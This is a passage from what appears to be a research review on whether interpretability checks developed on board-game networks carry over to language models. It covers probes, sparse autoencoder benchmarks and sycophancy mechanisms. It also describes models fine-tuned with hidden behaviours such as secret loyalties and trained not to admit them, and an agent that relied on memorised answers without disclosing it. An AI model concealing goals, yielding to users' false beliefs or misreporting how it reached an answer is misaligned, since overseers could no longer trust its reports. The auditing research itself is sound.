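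QUEEN would also be a good model for testing whether a model uses the features its explanation cites, because Leela's activations correspond to particular squares. In the knight fork, a researcher could replace the activations for d8 with those from a position where the queen stands elsewhere, and leave the text of the question unchanged. If QUEEN chose the move because of the fork, it should become less likely to play the check. If it still played the check and its explanation still cited an attack on the queen, the explanation would be unfaithful, even if it agreed with engine analysis.

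## Applying these checks to language models outside games

The checks on board-game networks depend on things that a game supplies. Checking a probe requires a complete state to compare its output with, scoring sparse features requires a list of candidate features, and testing an edit requires a rule that predicts how the output should change. Judging whether a move or an explanation is good requires something like an engine. Tasks outside games range from those that supply most of these things to those that supply almost none.

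| Task | Complete state | List of candidate features | Rule that predicts an edit's effect | Judge of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, for comparison | Yes, the board | Yes | Yes | Yes, for legality |
| Factual recall | No | In part, such as a city's country and language | In part, by convention | Yes, where the answer is known |
| Code | Yes, while the program runs | In part, such as variables and their values | Yes, by rerunning the program | In part, since tests can miss errors |
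| Formal proof | Yes, the assumptions and remaining goals | In part | Yes, for which steps stay valid | Yes for validity, no for whether a step helps |
| Open conversation | No | No | No | Only the opinions of people or other models |

Code is the domain most similar to a game. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about programs, runs Python code and records the value of every variable as it runs. A researcher could also change one value partway through, let the program continue, and use the result to predict the effect of the matching edit to a model's activations.

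In formal proof, a program called a proof assistant tracks the assumptions and the goals still to prove. It rejects invalid steps, but it can't tell whether a valid step brings the proof closer, whereas a chess engine can tell whether a move helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess for its training experiments partly because an engine can judge every step of a model's reasoning. Tests of language models usually check only the final answer.

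When testing how a model represents facts, researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as a right answer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one called RAVEL. It edits the activations for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, and counts the edit as clean if the model still gives French as the language spoken there. But people in a Japanese Paris might well speak Japanese. RAVEL is useful for measuring whether an edit can change one attribute without changing the others, but it has no equivalent of the rules of Othello to determine the right answer.

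In open conversation, there isn't even a convention for judging which replies are correct. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a sparse feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is most active when a text or image concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This leaves little doubt that the feature affects the output. But nobody can list which replies should appear and disappear after such an edit, whereas in Othello one can list the legal moves after flipping a disc.

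### Reading and editing a state

Before Othello-GPT, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed two general language models, BART and T5, for the state of a small world. In one task, a text gives the contents of several beakers and then describes changes to them. For each beaker, the probe uses the activations for the words that introduced it to predict its final contents. This can work only because BART and T5 process the input in both directions, so the activations for early words can carry information about later events. In GPT-type models, the activations for a word depend only on the text up to that word.

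Later work on code also found state information in language models. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes find representations of programs in models trained as coding agents. It also describes an experiment by Jin and Rinard in which linear probes recovered the programs' current and future execution states from a transformer trained on programs for a small grid world.

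Even when the correct state is fully known, a model may not store all of it in one place. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained probes to read up to 26 variables after each line of a program. At the best layer, the probes recovered the right value for only 30.87 percent of assigned variables and the whole state in 8.90 percent of cases. Yet the researchers could trace particular values through the network by patching activations. The model had the information it needed, but a linear probe could not read all of it from a single place.

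Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with the Othello work in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which tested general language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each text describes seven boxes containing objects, followed by operations such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A global probe had to predict where each object was, while a local probe had to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence.

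In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12 percent. The local probes reached nearly 90 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information about a box once it is clear which box the question is about, rather than updating a representation of all the boxes as it processes the text.

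A low probe score may just mean that the labels are wrong, as with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. But here the researchers also have causal evidence for another explanation. They ran the model on a second text with the objects shuffled and copied activations from the last word of that text into the first run. The model then named the objects at the corresponding positions in the first text, so the edit worked by changing a pointer to a place in the text, not the stored contents of a box.

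Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal with a tag that suppresses the removed object everywhere, not only in the box it left. This should cause errors when, for example, someone takes a jar out of one box while another jar remains elsewhere. They used the mechanism to predict new kinds of failure, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag. These results strongly support the interpretation, and obtaining them didn't require a readable world state.

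Their explanation for the difference from toy models is that each operation specifies the object it affects, so the model can look the object up later. This seems plausible, since an Othello move doesn't specify the discs it flips, which makes tracking the board more useful to Othello-GPT. If so, Othello-GPT is a poor guide to how language models handle ordinary stories, though perhaps a better one for text in which events have unstated consequences.

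### Do dictionary rankings carry over?

SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight kinds of measure, mainly using Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The earlier board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues included three of these designs: standard SAEs, standard SAEs with p-annealing, and Gated SAEs.

| Comparison | Chess and Othello models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| p-annealing against standard | p-annealing better | p-annealing better on absorption and on reconstruction at low L0 |
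| p-annealing against Gated | about equal on coverage | p-annealing better on absorption, Gated better on loss recovered |
| Larger against smaller dictionaries | larger better on coverage and board reconstruction | larger better on loss recovered, but worse on absorption |

The first two results carry over reasonably well, but the third does not. One reason may be that coverage favors dictionaries with more candidate features. The size ranges also differ, with SAEBench going from about 4,000 features to 65,000 while the board-game comparison only doubled the number.

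Three designs are too few to say whether board games predict rankings in general. The most successful design in SAEBench was the newer Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries. It came first on five measures but was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction. Ranking it against other designs on a board-game model would be an interesting test, because only some board features, such as "check" but not "knight on f3", have obvious broader and narrower versions.

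The language side of the comparison also has a problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests, which he had helped to develop. Two of them measure how trained classifiers change when the researcher switches off selected features. For example, in one test the researcher trains a classifier on data in which every doctor is male, then switches off the features for gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.

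With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAE received more training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. To find out which tests track real quality, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so that he could compute how well an SAE had recovered the true features. When many features were switched off, one of the two scores was negatively correlated with this recovery. Chanin recommends using neither score. Both were among the five measures on which the Matryoshka SAE had won.

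The other measures are poor at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. The most reliable of the remaining measures uses probes trained on an SAE's features for 113 datasets, up from five in the original version.

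Chanin's artificial activations come with a complete list of features, which no language model can provide. But he made them by adding up sparse features, so they already have the structure that SAEs assume. They can expose a bad measure, as they did here, but they can't show that a real model's activations have this structure.

A feature that detects a property well may also be a poor choice for editing the model's behavior. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites work by Tahimic and Cheng in which sparse features that predicted whether code was correct were not necessarily effective for steering the model. The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses therefore appears in language models as well.

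### Answers that later layers override

Leela sometimes finds the solution to a puzzle in its middle layers and then plays something else. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first to report a similar finding in language models. They gave models a few worked examples before each question, with either correct or false labels, and read a prediction from every layer. Early layers made similar predictions whether the labels were correct or false. After a critical layer, accuracy with the false labels declined from layer to layer. Removing certain late attention heads, which copy the false labels, reduced the effect. This is a fairly close match to Leela's behavior on those puzzles, though the cause is a misleading prompt rather than a general tendency toward cautious moves.

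Much of the later work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and the evidence there conflicts. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong answer. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer became dominant around layer 19. But the model had not developed a strong preference for the correct answer before then, so the later layers had little to override, despite the paper's title.

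*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found something closer to an override when the wrong hint was attributed to a physician. In Gemma-2-9B, the probability of the correct answer fell sharply at layer 28, while that of the hinted answer rose sharply.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's error but still agree. In twelve models, many of the attention heads that respond to false statements are also important when a user states a false belief. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, at 70 percent compared with 69. This is good evidence that these heads help the model avoid agreeing with a user's false belief. But a signal that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia contains less information than the answer "Canberra",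 whereas Leela's middle layers produce the winning move itself. Results from reading the layers also differed by model size, with an excess signal in the middle layers of 127 percent in Gemma-2-2B and zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far of why a correct answer often fails to appear. They used questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong letter. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the last word with those from the run without the suggestion. They then measured how much this restored the model's original preference for the correct letter, using the same kind of scale that Du used for ladders in Go.

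A control swapped the letters of two answers without stating any opinion, which gave the model a legitimate reason to change its letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching had an effect in the control only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. With a stated opinion, the effect began around layer 12. The opinion therefore arrives before the answer and biases the retrieval, so the model never retrieves the correct answer.

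This result also shows a weakness of reading predictions layer by layer. The method reveals only information already in the form of an answer, so it missed the opinion between layers 12 and 16. Language models also have no check equivalent to the tournament that Sandmann and colleagues held between Leela's intermediate policies.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppresses the model's original, correct answer and promotes another. This is much more like a forgotten puzzle. Such cases may be rare on tests of knowledge when the prompt applies no pressure. According to *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), earlier work found almost no gap between what models represent and what they answer on two common tests, MMLU and ARC.

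### Two views of a failure on Othello

Some would say that a method that fails on Othello should not be trusted on a language model. The Othello model is small, its training data is clean, and researchers can label millions of positions without error. If a method can't find a representation there that edits prove the model uses, it is unlikely to do better where the representations are messier and nobody can check the result.

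This argument is persuasive for failures that researchers have traced to the method itself, such as a preference for combined features over separate ones. It is weaker when the only evidence is a low score. The linear probes that failed on black and white discs succeeded once the labels changed, and the criterion made the SAE that found only nine board features look worse than it was.

The opposing view is that small models of rule-bound games favour methods suited to discrete features that someone can list. A knight is either on f3 or not, whereas politeness, doubt and the direction of an argument come in degrees and have no agreed list. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) raise a related concern about the board-game scores, that concepts meaningful to people may not match the model's own computations.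 The results on dictionary size and on the boxes support the opposing view, since in both cases a researcher would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the games.

Some findings from games do carry over to language models. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores after it. They then saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. This result concerns training rather than interpretation, but it suggests that chess models, though artificial, can teach us something about language models.

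Whether a method passes or fails on a board game, it is reasonable to ask why. If a method fails on Othello because it merges features that often occur together, it should also fail on language, where many features often occur together. If it fails because all legal moves were equally likely in training, the failure may not matter for models trained on other data.

### Supervised dictionaries for a narrow task

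Language has no equivalent of a game engine to check interpretations against, so researchers have built substitutes. Makelov and colleagues start from a well-understood task in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attributes that affect the model's prediction: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

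For each value of an attribute, they compute a vector from the average activations. For example,

u(Mary) = average of a when the answer is Mary − average of a over all sentences,

where a is the list of activations. Adding the vectors for all three attributes to the overall average gives a good approximation of a. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtract u(Mary) and add u(Anna).

To determine what effect an edit should have, Makelov and colleagues write a second sentence that is identical except that Anna replaces Mary. They insert the model's real activations from the second sentence into its run on the first, and record the next word it produces. An edit counts as correct if it leads to the same word. This is a clever replacement for the rules of a game because it requires only a sentence that differs in one respect, rather than a theory of what the model ought to do.

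The researchers then used the supervised vectors as a benchmark for SAEs. They allowed each SAE to remove or add at most two features in total. They also measured how much of the original description an edit removed, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of attributes could pass by overwriting the whole description. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, came close to the supervised vectors, and Gated SAEs were also competitive. Standard SAEs did markedly worse, and those trained on general web text did worse still.

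That last result matters most for practice, since SAEs for large models are normally trained on general text. The study's main limitation is that someone must first find the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that their sentences follow a rigid template. The vectors treat each attribute as either present or absent, which works as well for names as for chess pieces.

### Networks built from known programs

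Another option is to choose the mechanism first and build a network that contains it. Tracr generates a transformer's weights from a program written in a simple language for describing what transformers compute. The researcher then knows what every part does, but the weights look little like those that training produces.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make Tracr networks more realistic. It trains new transformers so that intervening on one part has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the Tracr network. The collection has 85 such models. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the programs, and the rest came from an existing set.

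Another model, with only six layers of four attention heads each, was trained to contain a simplified version of the mechanism that researchers had proposed for the Mary and John task. The training method can therefore also install a mechanism that nobody compiled from a program. Unlike even Othello-GPT, these networks come with a known correct answer about the mechanism, not just the state. But they are small, and people chose their mechanisms, so an interpretation method could do well on them by finding only the kind of structure a programmer would write.

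### Planting a behaviour for others to find

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) can give a full-sized language model a behaviour that its makers know and investigators must discover. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was also trained not to reveal it when asked.

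An automated investigator tried to identify the planted behaviours with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Behaviours were easier to identify in models that had learned them from made-up documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations, and training models more strongly not to admit the behaviours made the task harder. A tool's success rate on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor estimate of its success on another, let alone on a behaviour that nobody planted.

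*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a more specific reason for doubt. The researchers compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference contained information about the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers alone. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

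An automated investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, the method may be detecting an artefact of training on a single subject, much as the features for check in Chess-GPT were detecting a plus sign. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also made the behaviour harder to instil. Anyone who uses planted behaviours to validate a method should check that it still works on models trained with such a mixture.

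The people who plant a behaviour in a model also know only what the model does, not how it does it. Finding the behaviour therefore confirms a claim about the model's output, but the mechanism is still as unknown as in any other model.

### Grading automated interpretability agents

Language models can now do interpretability research, so researchers need a way to grade their findings. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of six mechanisms that people had already analysed. For each part, the agent designed and ran experiments, then wrote an explanation of the part's role. GPT-5 then compared these explanations with the published ones.

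The agent did fairly well by this standard, but the standard has several problems. One is that the published explanations may be wrong. One paper described an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that disagreed with the paper's description would lose a point, even though it might be right.

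The agent may also have memorised the answer in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John task without giving it any experimental data, it listed the individual heads and their roles. During its actual investigation, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms in its explanations, so a reader would not have noticed that it might be relying on memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the answer.

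The researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to measure the effect of memory. Accuracy fell substantially only when the scrambled part exceeded 70 percent. Memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, since scrambling would then not have reduced accuracy at all. But the small effect of moderate scrambling could mean either that the agent relied partly on memory or that it could still detect the pattern in partly scrambled results.

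The comparison also doesn't account for how the agent reached its answer. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per part, but a simpler system that wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of results scored about as well. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it tests its ideas on new sentences. They may be right, but their scores provide no evidence of that advantage.

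Games would help in particular with the problem of answers remembered from publications. A researcher can train a new network on a new, unpublished variant of Othello and still check every claim about the board. For language models, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measure this change for every pair of heads and check whether heads that an agent has grouped together are more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

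On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average in five tasks, while the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged close to zero in most tasks. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the experts' more closely. The measure can therefore detect a poor grouping without anyone having to judge which grouping is right, but it can't show whether the description attached to a group is true. An agent could sort every head correctly and still be wrong about what each group does.
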